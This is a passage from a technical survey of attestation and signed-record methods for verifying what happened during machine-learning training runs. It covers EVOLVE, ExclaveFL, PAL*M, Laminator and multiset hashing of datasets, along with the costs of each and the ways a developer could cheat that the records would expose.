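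### EVOLVE and proof of execution

Restricting which code can load does not protect a machine from bugs in the approved code. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (Chantasantitam, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, gives two examples: an attacker could load a malicious checkpoint after launch, or corrupt the weights in memory. The thesis presents EVOLVE, a monitor that produces a "proof of execution", which is evidence that a requested operation ran and that no other operation altered its output.

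EVOLVE rewrites a program as the developer compiles it. Memory writes then go through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware, except for writes to the stack, where functions keep temporary variables. The monitor also checks indirect calls, in which the program determines at run time which function to call.

Suppose a machine holds two models and a client asks for the first. The monitor lets only the first model's code and any shared library code write to the output. It blocks attempts to change the input or its own records. Four flags indicate whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether a forbidden write occurred, and whether a forbidden call occurred. The monitor places the flags in REPORTDATA with the input and the output, so the hardware signs them all together.

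Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on a small scale, running decision trees and small neural networks on an ordinary processor in a virtual machine with 2 gigabytes of memory. The models classified items from five public datasets, and the largest took up 29 megabytes. With EVOLVE, an average request took 1.07 times as long for the decision trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks. The team did not test EVOLVE on training or on a large language model. They used mathematical proofs to verify the functions that make the monitor's decisions, but not the whole monitor.

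Applying EVOLVE to large-model training would require a substantial redesign. It cannot see writes on the GPU. NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel, but EVOLVE currently supports only programs that run directly on the firmware. Each write through the monitor takes about half a microsecond, so a single update to a model with a billion weights would take more than eight minutes if each weight needed a separate monitored write.

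EVOLVE also assumes that code is read-only and that the developer has rewritten it before launch, so it does not account for kernels compiled during the run. It would not solve the problem of unreviewed Python either. If a developer put a Python interpreter through EVOLVE's compiler, the monitor would attribute a script's writes to the interpreter, which is approved code. All four flags could therefore be correct even if the script trained the model on the wrong objective.

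### Changing a run while it is under way

Engineers have long changed large training runs partway through. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a language model with 175 billion parameters on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. After a manual restart, training resumed from the last checkpoint.

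Other changes at Meta affected the training procedure. When the loss began to rise out of control, the team lowered the learning rate (the step size η) and went back to an earlier checkpoint. It reduced the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. It tried a simpler optimiser, found that progress stalled, and returned to the original one. It also moved to a newer version of Megatron, the training software, in the middle of the run, so a hash taken at launch would identify only the older version.

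A more recent run allows a closer count. Marin, a project that develops its models in public, published a retrospective on a model with 32 billion parameters, trained for 192,000 steps on 6.4 trillion tokens. Changes along the way were part of the plan. Marin's account of an earlier and smaller model explains that the team started that run without fully knowing the best recipe. In the larger run, the history of the released model contains nine points at which the training setup changed:

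| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 18,500 | The run moves from four groups of processors to three, and each batch shrinks from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 |
| 21,010 | The run moves to another type of processor, and the batch returns to 8,192 |
| About 56,400 | The limit on gradient size falls from 1.0 to 0.2 |
| About 72,200 | A new filter reduces unusually large weight updates |
| No step given | The trainer begins to skip some large updates altogether |
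| About 74,000 | The team accidentally turns off the filter for a few thousand steps |
| 80,000 | The model gets a new architecture, with an extra normalisation step, and keeps its existing weights |
| 160,000 | The final phase begins, with a new data mixture, a new shuffling method and a falling learning rate |
| About 174,000 | The team adds a dataset of Python code and reduces the share of other sources |

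The count leaves out automatic recoveries. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the early part of the run used processors that Google could reclaim at any time, and the run recovered almost automatically when it did. The count also leaves out work the team abandoned, including two attempts to rescue the run at step 80,000 and a complete first version of the final phase. That version used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the number used to train the released model.

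The abandoned version's mathematics data included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team had corrected the preprocessing code to remove them, but the cluster was still using a copy of the data from before the correction. Marin later restarted from step 160,000 with different mathematics data. A verifier who attested the corrected code and assumed that it had produced the abandoned version's data would have wrongly concluded that the test questions had been removed. An outside kernel cache creates the same problem because the output of an old or different program is used in place of the measured program's output.

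### Change orders and what they cost

A developer can record planned changes with signed change orders, each of which starts a new measured segment of the run. Suppose the team wants to change the data mixture at step 160,000. The running machine saves a checkpoint, hashes it and signs the hash in a quote. The developer writes an order that contains the checkpoint's hash, the old and new settings, and the hash of the new image. An auditor signs the order. A new virtual machine starts from the new image, confirms that it received the right checkpoint, and continues training.

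The nine changes in the Marin run would have divided it into ten segments. Restarts after hardware failures also need new quotes, but they don't need new approval if the image and settings stay the same. Signed records can link the segments, as the next section explains.

Waiting for a signature could waste a lot of cluster time. If a two-month run had nine changes and the whole cluster stood idle for an hour each time, the delay would be about 0.6 percent of the run. If each approval took a day, it would be 15 percent. Recompiling kernels adds a smaller delay. Meta's team restarted roughly 105 times, and if each restart had required ten minutes to fill an empty kernel cache, this would have added 17.5 hours, or a little over 1 percent of the run.

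The auditor could avoid most of the waiting by approving a range of changes in advance. For example, the image might allow the developer to lower the learning rate at any time but require a signature for new data. Where the law requires only an accurate account, the developer could make the change first and send the signed order to the auditor afterwards. Reporting the change afterwards would be too late under an agreement that forbids certain kinds of training.

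Some systems can change a training run without stopping it, so there is no new launch to measure. *AutoRL* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for running reinforcement learning, lists six changes made to one reasoning run without a restart. Four repaired the grader used for training, and the other two adjusted a penalty that limits how far the model moves from a reference model. To make such edits visible, the trainer would have to record each one in a run-time register before applying it. The software described in *Interactive Training* (2025) also allows changes during a run, and it logs every intervention so that others can replay it. However, a developer who wanted to mislead could edit an ordinary log like this unless hardware signed the entries.

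### Changes that a record does not explain

Many changes are hard to verify only because nobody has recorded them in a form that a verifier can trust. Examples include a late import from a verified disk, a kernel compiled from measured source, and a restart from an unchanged checkpoint. Another is the accidental loss of Marin's filter, which a record of the settings would have shown as soon as it happened. In these cases, a verifier can still bridge the semantic gap despite dynamic code, but this takes more evidence and makes the software less convenient to use.

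A verifier can know exactly how the learning rate changed and still struggle to describe the effect. By the equation for a training step, a lower rate makes every example in the affected batches count for less at that step, but later steps build on the altered weights, so the equation alone can't be used to work out how much less the finished model will have learned from those examples. A rule that skips large updates affects claims about data more directly. The trainer may read a batch, compute its gradient and then leave the weights unchanged, so a list of the data it read would overstate what it trained on.

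The order of the data can also affect training. Marin's first shuffling method placed record number (a·x + b) mod N at position x, where N is the number of records. Every record appeared exactly once, but similar records could end up close together. In the abandoned final phase, the training loss shifted abruptly near step 190,000, although nobody had changed the data mixture. The team suspected the shuffling method and replaced it. A verifier could have confirmed the formula and every record without predicting the shift.

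Changes to what the developer is trying to teach are the hardest to interpret. In another run described in *AutoRL*, the pool of coding tasks shrank from more than 700 to 656 and then to 453. *AutoRL* does not treat this as a new training objective. A regulator might disagree, since removing tasks changes which behaviour earns rewards even if the grader and the loss function stay the same. Someone would have to examine the removed tasks to settle the matter. Repairs to a grader raise a similar question. If the grader is a short program, a reviewer can compare the two versions and may be able to tell whether the repair fixed a mistake or introduced a different goal. If the grader is another language model, the signed record would identify the old and new weights, but the reviewer would still have to find out how the two models' grading differs.

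## Signed records made while training runs

A launch hash doesn't cover what a training program does after launch, including reading data, updating weights and saving checkpoints. Run-time registers can show which code and settings the program loaded, but they don't connect the data it read with the weights it produced. To connect them, the program can issue a runtime record after each operation. This signed statement binds together hashes of the operation's inputs, code and outputs. PAL*M, the TDX system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, does this by placing the hashes in REPORTDATA.

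ExclaveFL, which Guo and colleagues are due to present at a cloud-computing conference in November 2026, covers a whole training job with such records. They designed it for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Four hospitals, for instance, might each train a copy of the model on their own patients' data. A coordinator combines their updates into a new version and sends it back, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. A hospital could skip a privacy step to save money, or the coordinator could leave out one hospital's updates. A regulator checking a developer has much the same problem, because the training runs on machines that somebody else controls.

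### One record for each operation

Guo and colleagues object to relying on launch attestation for two reasons. First, the launch hash typically leaves out the dataset, so to connect the hash to the final model, an auditor would have to repeat the training and hope to get the same weights. Second, earlier designs depend on secrets in memory. A participant's TEE attests itself once and then sends updates over an encrypted connection. Anyone who extracts the connection's key from memory can send false updates that appear to come from the attested code.

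ExclaveFL therefore runs each task in an "exclave", which protects code and data from interference but doesn't try to keep them secret. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor where the machine's software cannot read it. If an attacker managed to read all of the main memory, the training data would leak, but the attacker still couldn't forge a record. Each record has the form

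record = Sign( sk ; in, code, out )

where sk is the signing key, *code* is the hash of the task's software, and *in* and *out* are lists of named hashes, such as those of the training data and the model weights. In each round, a hospital makes one record for local training and another for adding random noise, which limits what its update can reveal about any one patient. The coordinator makes one record for combining the updates and another for producing the new model.

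A record establishes only that the code produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs at least once. A hospital could run the training task twenty times with different random seeds, send on the update it preferred and delete the other nineteen records. An auditor would see nothing wrong, because the deleted records don't lead to the final model. The participants could remove most of this choice by fixing the seeds in advance.

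### How a skipped step shows up

To audit the job, someone collects the records and builds a graph from them:

1. Check the signature on every record and discard any record that fails.
2. List the records under each of their input hashes.
3. For each output hash, look up the records that have it as an input, and draw an edge from each of them back to the record that produced it.

In symbols, an edge runs from record y to record x when inᵧ ∩ outₓ is not empty. The auditor can follow these edges back from the final model to everything that led to it. Nobody has to trust the service that stores the records, because an altered record fails its signature check and a missing record that contributed to the model leaves a gap in the graph.

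Guo and colleagues list five claims that an auditor can check this way:

| Claim | A way to cheat | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ran the agreed code | A hospital edits the training task to ignore some patients | A code hash that is not on the approved list |
| Data arrived unaltered | Someone changes an update on its way to the coordinator | An output that matches no input, so an edge is missing |
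| Every update received noise, and the coordinator used them all | A hospital bypasses the noise task, or the coordinator drops a hospital | A connected graph with the wrong shape |
| The dataset stayed the same | A hospital swaps in other data between rounds | A different dataset hash in later records |
| The hospital sanitised its data | A hospital trains on the raw data | A training input that matches no output of the sanitisation task |

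The last claim is closest to what a regulator might ask. Suppose the raw dataset has hash A and the sanitisation task turns it into a dataset with hash B. The training record should list B as its input. If the hospital skipped the task, the training record lists A, and the auditor can spot the mismatch without seeing any patient data. In the team's test, the task used a small classifier to find and remove toxic text. It took 257 seconds for each participant's dataset and added about 2 percent to the training time. The graph can show that the classifier ran and that training used its output, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the classifier catches most toxic text.

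The auditor also has to know what the graph should look like. This is easy in federated learning, because the participants agree on the job beforehand. When a developer works alone, there is no such agreement, so the auditor can't tell that a sanitisation task is missing unless a rule or a public claim requires one.

ExclaveFL is explicitly not designed to detect data that someone poisoned before training began. A hospital that invents patients and then follows every step will produce a perfect graph. The system also can't force anyone to hand over records, though a regulator could treat missing records as a failed audit.

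### Costs and the missing firmware

ExclaveFL reduced training throughput by 5 to 11 percent across six small models, compared with unprotected training. The largest model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which four participants trained on one H100 GPU each. Its throughput fell by just under 10 percent, and running the ordinary federated-learning software in confidential virtual machines accounted for about 4 percentage points of that drop. In an audit of synthetic records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 megabytes.

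Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, but hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds. At that rate, hashing the weights of a model the size of Marin's, with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take 44 seconds. Hashing them after each of the run's 192,000 steps would take 98 days on one machine. A large cluster could divide the work, but it would be more practical to make records only at checkpoints and rely on the measured code in between.

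The GPUs in a large cluster also exchange gradients at every step, whereas the participants in these tests exchanged updates over only ten rounds. Recording every exchange would add a lot of overhead. Encrypted connections between attested machines are the obvious alternative, but they require keeping keys in memory, which Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

True exclaves don't exist yet. On current AMD machines, software in the virtual machine uses a secret key to communicate with the security processor. An exclave would instead use a memory page that only the virtual machine and the security processor can access, which requires a change to AMD's proprietary firmware. The prototype uses a virtual TPM instead, which is a software version of a security chip and runs at a higher privilege level than the training task. The virtual TPM holds its own signing key and shares the main processor's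 caches with software that an attacker may control, so a side-channel attack might expose the key. Exclaves were meant to remove this risk.

Even with new firmware, the design depends on the key staying inside the security processor, and attackers can already extract it from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips.

### Who holds the signing key

Whether a dishonest developer can sign a false record depends on who controls the signing key and the software that fills in the record.

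In Laminator, a system from Duddu and colleagues, an SGX enclave trains the model and signs hashes of the weights, architecture, dataset and training configuration. The software hashes each file while reading it into memory. The verifier keeps a list of which enclave may sign which kind of claim, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy can't sign claims about a training run. Another enclave can compute a property of the dataset, such as the ratio of women to men, and sign it together with the dataset's hash. For facts that no program can compute, such as where the data came from, the verifier relies on certificates from outside organisations. Laminator would catch a dishonest developer as long as the SGX key is safe and a reviewer has understood the enclave's code.

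A model often passes through several companies before release. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) puts a recording program in each company's pipeline. The program runs on Intel TDX, signs with a key generated inside the TEE, and includes in each new record the hashes of the records for its inputs. The records go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. The design assumes that cloud providers, model-sharing sites and developers may cheat, but it trusts the operators of the log and the verifiers.

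Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that GPU attestation is still a gap in Atlas. The recording program will hash and sign whatever weights an unattested GPU returns. Atlas could therefore detect changes made to a file between stages, but it offers weaker evidence of whether a developer cheated during GPU training.

A third party could do the training instead. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that accepts a dataset, a model and a list of settings, then runs the training itself. It signs a list of all inputs and outputs with its own key, without using a TEE. The developer never has access to the machine, so it can't lie about which settings the platform used. The team suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. The service would avoid the problem of a developer having physical access to the attestation hardware,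 but the developer would have to hand over its data and model.

The platform has to prevent developers from running their own code, because that code could falsify the record. It currently offers only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression. Model files can also contain code, so the platform loads them in a restricted mode inside an isolated container. An attacker who escaped from the container could still interfere with training. Vandendriessche and colleagues also say that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass their checks. Frontier model developers write their own training software, so they would probably find the platform's restrictions unacceptable.

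*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes checking signed claims about a model before another organisation uses it. The publisher signs a description of the model's data, code, software versions, settings and hardware, and ties that description to the hash of the model file. An automated gate checks the signature, scans the file for malicious code, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

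The signature shows who made the claims and which file they refer to. It would reveal whether someone had substituted another file, and the gate would catch a careless publisher who omitted the documentation. But a dishonest developer can sign a false description, and the gate can't check it against independent evidence of what happened during training. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed descriptions will always exist or be reliable, so they propose quarantining a model with too little evidence. Their paper is a position paper, with tests planned but no results yet.

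### Facts that disappear when the computation ends

Nobody can measure a training run's electricity use after the run ends, unlike the number of records in a dataset, which anyone who obtains the dataset can count again. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, call facts like electricity use "ephemeral" and argue that a system has to capture them while the computation is running.

In CACTEE, a small SGX program is the only administrator of a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. The virtual machine runs a public program on a confidential dataset, model or piece of software. The SGX program signs a certificate containing hashes of the public program, its inputs and its outputs, along with the machine's location and energy use. The SGX program creates its signing key when it starts and puts a hash of the matching public key in its own quote, so anyone can check the certificate after the SGX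 program has shut down.

CACTEE estimates location from the cloud provider's own statement, internet-address databases and the time signals take to reach servers in known cities. A dishonest host can lengthen those times by routing traffic through a proxy, and the method may name the wrong country near a border. The energy figure is also an estimate, based partly on the processors' specifications, because software in a virtual machine can't read the hardware's power sensors. Signing the estimates prevents someone from changing them later, but doesn't make them more accurate. Akkus and Rimac present both estimation methods as proofs of concept.

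Other facts about training are lost unless they are recorded while it runs, and these may matter more. For example, Marin's trainer skipped some large updates, and the final weights don't show which batches it skipped. A measured trainer could write each skipped batch to a log and include the log's hash among its outputs. The log wouldn't depend on the developer's memory, but CACTEE assumes an intact TEE, so a developer who attacked the hardware could falsify it.

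The systems that researchers have built differ in what they tested, so their costs don't allow a fair ranking:

| System | What signs | Largest test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExclaveFL | Virtual TPM, in place of a security processor | Language model with 124 million parameters | 5–11% lower throughput |
| Laminator | SGX hardware | Image classifier with 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.32% more time to attest a training run |
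| Atlas | Key generated inside TDX | Fine-tuning of BERT and of a search-ranking model | Under 8% more training time, in preliminary tests |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's own key | Small TensorFlow jobs on one consumer GPU | About 0.4 seconds per job |
| CACTEE | SGX program | Twelve analyses and software builds, with no training run | From 2.5 minutes to 3 hours for the whole task |

Laminator's figure understates the total overhead because it excludes the overhead of using SGX itself. Without GPU support, Duddu and colleagues took 59 hours to train a model with only 2 million parameters on five passes over 37,500 film reviews.

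### What a hashed configuration file proves

Developers usually keep their training settings in a configuration file, which a runtime record can include as an input. Suppose the file contains these lines:

    loss: cross_entropy
    learning_rate: 0.0003

If the measured program hashed the configuration file as it read it, the record shows that this exact file was an input, so the developer can't later claim to have used a different one. But the program may have ignored a line in the file, or a command typed at launch may have overridden it. Settings that aren't in the file take default values from the code. A more useful record would include a hash of the settings after the program has applied every default and override.

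The word `cross_entropy` has no fixed meaning either. The program uses it to look up a function, and the name usually refers to −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. PyTorch's standard version skips any token with the label −100, so labels in the dataset can act as a mask. It also has an option called label smoothing, which changes the loss for each token to

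− (1 − ε) log p(x) − (ε / V) Σᵥ log p(v)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the sum runs over all of them, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε above zero, the loss also discourages the model from being too certain. Other code can also replace the function altogether, as in the earlier PyTorch example. The configuration file and its hash would stay the same in all these cases.

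To find out which loss the trainer minimised, a verifier therefore has to read both the configuration and the code that interprets it, and check how that code treats labels in the data. Similarly, the attestation that Duddu and colleagues describe can confirm that the trainer used a differentially private algorithm, but not that the programmer implemented it correctly.

Tan and colleagues would record settings such as the learning rate and random seeds as hashes. A regulator could check the settings only once the developer revealed them. A competitor could also guess common settings from the hash unless the developer added a random string, as in a cryptographic commitment.

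### Joining records into a history

Suppose a developer filters a corpus, pretrains a model on what remains, and fine-tunes the model on example conversations. It makes three records:

| Stage | Inputs | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Raw corpus C₀, settings | F | Filtered corpus C₁ |
| Pretrain | C₁, settings, random seed | P | Weights W₁ |
| Fine-tune | W₁, conversations D, settings | T | Weights W₂ |

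A verifier who hashes the released weights and gets W₂ can find the fine-tuning record. That record leads to W₁, the pretraining record leads to C₁, and the filtering record leads to C₀. If reviewers have read F, P and T, the verifier can conclude that pretraining used only text that had passed the filter.

Records can link the segments of an interrupted run in the same way if each record covers the complete checkpoint, which includes the weights, the optimiser's state and the trainer's position in the data. If the record covered only the weights, a developer could alter the optimiser's state between segments, and this would affect the next updates to the model.

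If the developer secretly trains W₁ on extra textbooks before fine-tuning, producing weights W₁′, the fine-tuning record will have W₁′ as its input, but no record will have W₁′ as its output. The verifier can tell that something happened between the two stages, but not whether it was a month of training or a harmless change of file format, since either one changes the hash. Honest developers therefore have to record every conversion, or their histories will have the same gaps as those of dishonest ones. AIBoMGen doesn't yet join its records into a history, because it covers only the training step.

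A verifier who can hash the released weights can detect a secret stage after fine-tuning just as easily. If the developer offers the model only through an online service, the verifier also needs evidence of which weights the service runs. Laminator can sign a separate record binding each answer to its question and the model.

A secret stage at the beginning leaves no visible gap in the records, because every history starts with inputs that have no earlier record. The developer could add documents to the raw corpus before hashing it as C₀, or have another model write the conversations in D. The verifier therefore needs a rule about acceptable starting points. These might include random weights generated by the measured program, a public model with a known hash, or a dataset that someone has inspected. In this example, both C₀ and D would have to meet the rule.

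The pretraining program could also read a file without recording it. The three records would still be consistent with each other, and only a review of P could reveal the omission.

The history can continue after training. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to sign a benchmark score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the model's hash is W₂, the verifier knows the score belongs to the model with this training history.

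Schnabl and colleagues' prototype had too little memory for the full 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so they compressed its weights to 4 bits each. Their design includes a separate signed record of the compression that links the original model's hash to the compressed model's. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the full model scored 58.9 percent on an ordinary GPU. They attribute the difference to the compression and the context size. A verifier with signed records of both the compression and the test still has to decide whether the compressed model's score is a fair guide to the full model.

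## Committing to a dataset and logging what the loader reads

A signed record of a training run identifies the dataset by a hash. A large corpus doesn't fit in a machine's protected memory, so the trainer leaves it on a disk that the host controls and reads a few records at a time, usually in random order. The hash may therefore not match the text the model trained on, depending on when and how the software computes it.

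### Data that changes between the check and the use

The simplest method is to hash the whole file before training and compare the result with the committed value. But the host can replace the file after the hashes match, so that the trainer reads different text for the rest of the run while the final quote still contains the approved hash. Hashing the file again at the end wouldn't help, because the host can put the original back first. This is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas is exposed to it because Atlas hashes whole files.

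The trainer can avoid the attack by copying the file into protected memory, hashing the copy and training only on the copy. Laminator, from Duddu and colleagues, works this way, and PyTorch can then read the copy in any order without further checks. PAL\*M does much the same when the dataset is small enough. The virtual machine in its tests had 128 gigabytes of memory, far less than the 60 terabytes that a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up at four bytes per token.

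For a corpus that stays on disk, the loader (the part of the trainer that fetches data) has to check each record as it reads it. It can verify the records against a Merkle root kept in protected memory, much as dm-verity does with a disk's blocks. ExclaveFL protects its data disk with a Merkle tree. If the host swaps a record, the check fails when the loader reads it, and the trainer can stop. But every check would still pass if the trainer read only half the records or read some ten times.

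A multiset hash covers this gap. As the loader reads each record, it adds the record to a running hash. The final value depends on which records the loader read and how many times, but not on their order. The verifier compares this value with one computed from the committed dataset. The verifier can detect a mismatch only at the end of the run, after the trainer has used the wrong data.

| | One hash of the file | Merkle root | Multiset hash |
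|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data can stay | Protected memory | Untrusted disk | Untrusted disk |
| When a swapped record shows up | Before training | When the loader reads it | After the last record |
| Reveals skipped or repeated records | No | No | Yes |
| What the verifier needs beforehand | Hash of the file | Root of the tree | Multiset hash of the dataset |

A careful design could use both a Merkle tree, to stop the run as soon as the host tampers with a record, and a multiset hash, to show whether the loader has read the whole dataset.

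### How PAL*M hashes records in any order

PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a multiset hash for datasets on disk. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced this kind of function to check a computer's memory. The version in PAL\*M multiplies the hashes of the records:

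MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b), taken over every record b in the collection

Here M_b is the number of times b occurs, and h maps a record to a number in a finite field. PAL\*M multiplies these numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime.

Suppose, for example, that the prime is 101 and three records hash to 7, 20 and 45. Reading them in that order gives 7 × 20 = 140, which leaves a remainder of 39 after division by 101, and then 39 × 45 = 1,755, which leaves 38. Reading them in the order 45, 7, 20 gives remainders of 12 and then 38 again. A chain of hashes like the one in TDX's run-time registers would give a different result for each order, so the verifier would have to know the order to check it.

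Multiplying hashes is much slower than combining them with exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit, but Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha (2016) explain in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* that exclusive-or is insecure. With 256-bit hashes, a developer with a few hundred candidate records can solve a set of linear equations to find a selection that produces any hash it wants. With multiplication, producing the same hash from a different collection is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known practical solution for large enough primes. They give about 3,200 bits as the usual size for 128-bit security, so PAL\*M's prime is somewhat small by that standard.

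PAL\*M hashes each record together with its index, which is its position in the dataset. Without the index, the host could swap records, returning record 42 when the loader requested record 17 and record 17 when the loader requested record 42. The product would be the same because the loader would still have read the same collection. With the index, the loader hashes the text of record 42 joined to the number 17. That pair doesn't occur in the committed dataset, so the product changes. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that a host that passed off wrong records undetected would have found two different collections with the same multiset hash.

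PAL\*M then uses the dataset's hash in its definition of a training run. In symbols:

trained model = Train( dataset, configuration, architecture, tokenizer )

The software hashes all four inputs and the trained model, using the multiset hash for a dataset on disk and an ordinary hash for everything else. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation report. `Train` stands for whatever the measured code does when a client requests training, so the verifier still needs a review of that code. The definition has no entry for starting weights, which suits a run from scratch. A separate definition for fine-tuning adds the hash of the existing model.

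A publisher may have released only an ordinary hash of the dataset, which a verifier can't compare with a product. PAL\*M can therefore read the dataset once, compute both values and sign them as a pair. Doing so took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of novels that researchers use as training text. Later runs on the same dataset can reuse the signed pair.

The method requires the loader to read every record exactly once. It extends easily to a run with three complete passes, because each record appears three times and the product is the one-pass value cubed. A run that stops partway through a pass is harder, since nobody can compute its expected hash without knowing which records the loader reached. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for partial reads.

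### What the hashing costs

The team measured PAL\*M on Intel TDX with one NVIDIA H100. It compared runs with and without PAL\*M in the same kind of confidential virtual machine, so the overhead below doesn't include TDX's own overhead.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M, data on disk | With PAL\*M, data on disk | Overhead on disk | Overhead in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 5.61% | 0.014% |
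| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.40% | 0.19% |
| Computing statistics of BookCorpus | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 42.50% | 0.021% |
| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 37.64% | 0.44% |

The percentages are shares of the total time with PAL\*M, so the figure of 42.5 percent for the statistics job means that it took 74 percent longer than it did without measurement.

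Adding a record to the multiset hash took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation, so the relative overhead depends on how much other work the machine does per record. Training on one record took about 43 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 311 for Llama-3.1-8B. Collecting statistics took less than 4 milliseconds a record, so hashing was a large part of that job, but a developer only has to compute a dataset's statistics once.

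These tests were small. The preprocessed BookCorpus had only about 572,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 8,192, has about 1.8 billion records. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, one worker would need about 51 days to hash them all. Split equally among 1,000 workers, the job would take about 73 minutes.

Seventy-three minutes is very little when spread over a whole run. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on one such sequence takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly nine seconds, thousands of times as long as it takes to hash the sequence.

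Better code could also reduce the 51 days. PAL\*M's measuring software is written in Python and spends most of its time on arithmetic with the large prime. When the team replaced the prime with an elliptic curve, hashing time fell by 47 percent. However, the time their simple elliptic-curve method takes varies with the data, so they recommend it only for public datasets. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues avoided that problem with a different method and processed over 3 million items a second on one ordinary processor. At that speed, the multiset step for 1.8 billion records would take about ten minutes. Reading and hashing the 60 terabytes of text would take longer, roughly eleven and a half hours at the rate Guo and colleagues measured for ordinary hashing.

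It is less clear how to combine the work of many machines. Each machine can hash its own share of the data, and because the hash function is a product, multiplying the partial hashes gives the hash of the whole dataset. If one machine reads the wrong data, the result won't match the committed hash, but the mismatch won't show which machine caused it. Machines in a large run also exchange gradients, so a single corrupted machine can affect every copy of the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues left proofs of distributed training, including how to handle corrupted machines, to future work. Since all frontier models train on many machines, PAL\*M has not yet been shown to work for the runs regulators care about most.

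### Recording when the model saw each record

A matching multiset hash shows which records the loader read, but not in what order. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that models trained on the same data in different orders can behave differently. The verifier therefore also needs evidence of the order in which the run used the records.

PAL\*M's security proof uses Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, the machine requests records in the order of their indices, so two runs with equal hashes must have read the same sequence. This doesn't hold for a real trainer that shuffles the data, because every shuffle gives the same hash.

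The easiest way to fix the order of the records is to fix the code that chooses it. This code is the sampler, the part of the loader that picks the next record, and it usually gets its random choices from a seed. If the image contains the sampler and the signed configuration contains the seed, a verifier can compute the whole order without a log. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has a mode in which the verifier recomputes each batch's record numbers from the seed and the step number. The developer has to commit to the seed before training, so that it can't train with several seeds and pick the run it prefers.

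In practice a seed often isn't enough. A machine fails and the loader resumes in the wrong place, or an engineer changes the mixture during the run. A sample-level log records what the loader actually did. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, designed one for a different purpose, which was to repeat a training run with some records removed. It writes 32 bytes for each microbatch, the small group of records that a GPU processes at once:

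| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Short tag computed from the record numbers, in order | 8 |
| Random seed | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4 |
| Number of the weight update | 4 |
| Size of the microbatch | 2 |
| Marker for the end of an update | 2 |
| Checksum | 4 |

A separate file lists the full record numbers in order. With this log, a fixed software environment and a saved checkpoint, the system reproduced all 2.8 billion values in a model exactly, which is good evidence that the log left out nothing that affected the result. The tests used a single GPU.

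A pretraining log needs more detail, because a sequence is rarely a single document. Documents vary in length, so the loader packs several into one sequence and may split the last one. In four tests on a model with 160 million parameters, X compared leaving the places of removed records empty with repacking the remaining records to close the gaps, and the final weights differed every time. Some loaders also augment the data by altering it at random, for example by moving the middle of a program to the end so that the model learns to fill in missing code.

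For each piece of a document, a log could therefore hold the batch and position (8 bytes), the number of the shard, or file, containing the document (4 bytes), the offset within that file (8 bytes), the length (4 bytes), the epoch, or pass over the data (2 bytes), and the seed for any augmentation (8 bytes), for a total of 34 bytes. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 15 trillion tokens make 15 billion documents, and the log takes up about 510 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the 60 terabytes of tokens.

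Even a detailed log of this kind can be unreliable. X's checksum catches accidental damage, but a developer who edited an entry could recompute the checksum. A hash chain, like the one in the runtime registers, makes editing harder. *Training Witnesses* (2026) links its records of training steps this way and signs them. A measured loader could do the same and put the last hash in its runtime record.

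The loader must also produce the log. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, for any tolerance a verifier might allow, there are datasets whose ordinary training logs could equally have come from training on another dataset with no records in common. A developer who writes the log might exploit this, and signing the log afterwards would only preserve the false account. Falsifying the log is much harder when the loader measures each record as it enters protected memory, provided the code is sound and the hardware is genuine.

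### What a commitment establishes about content

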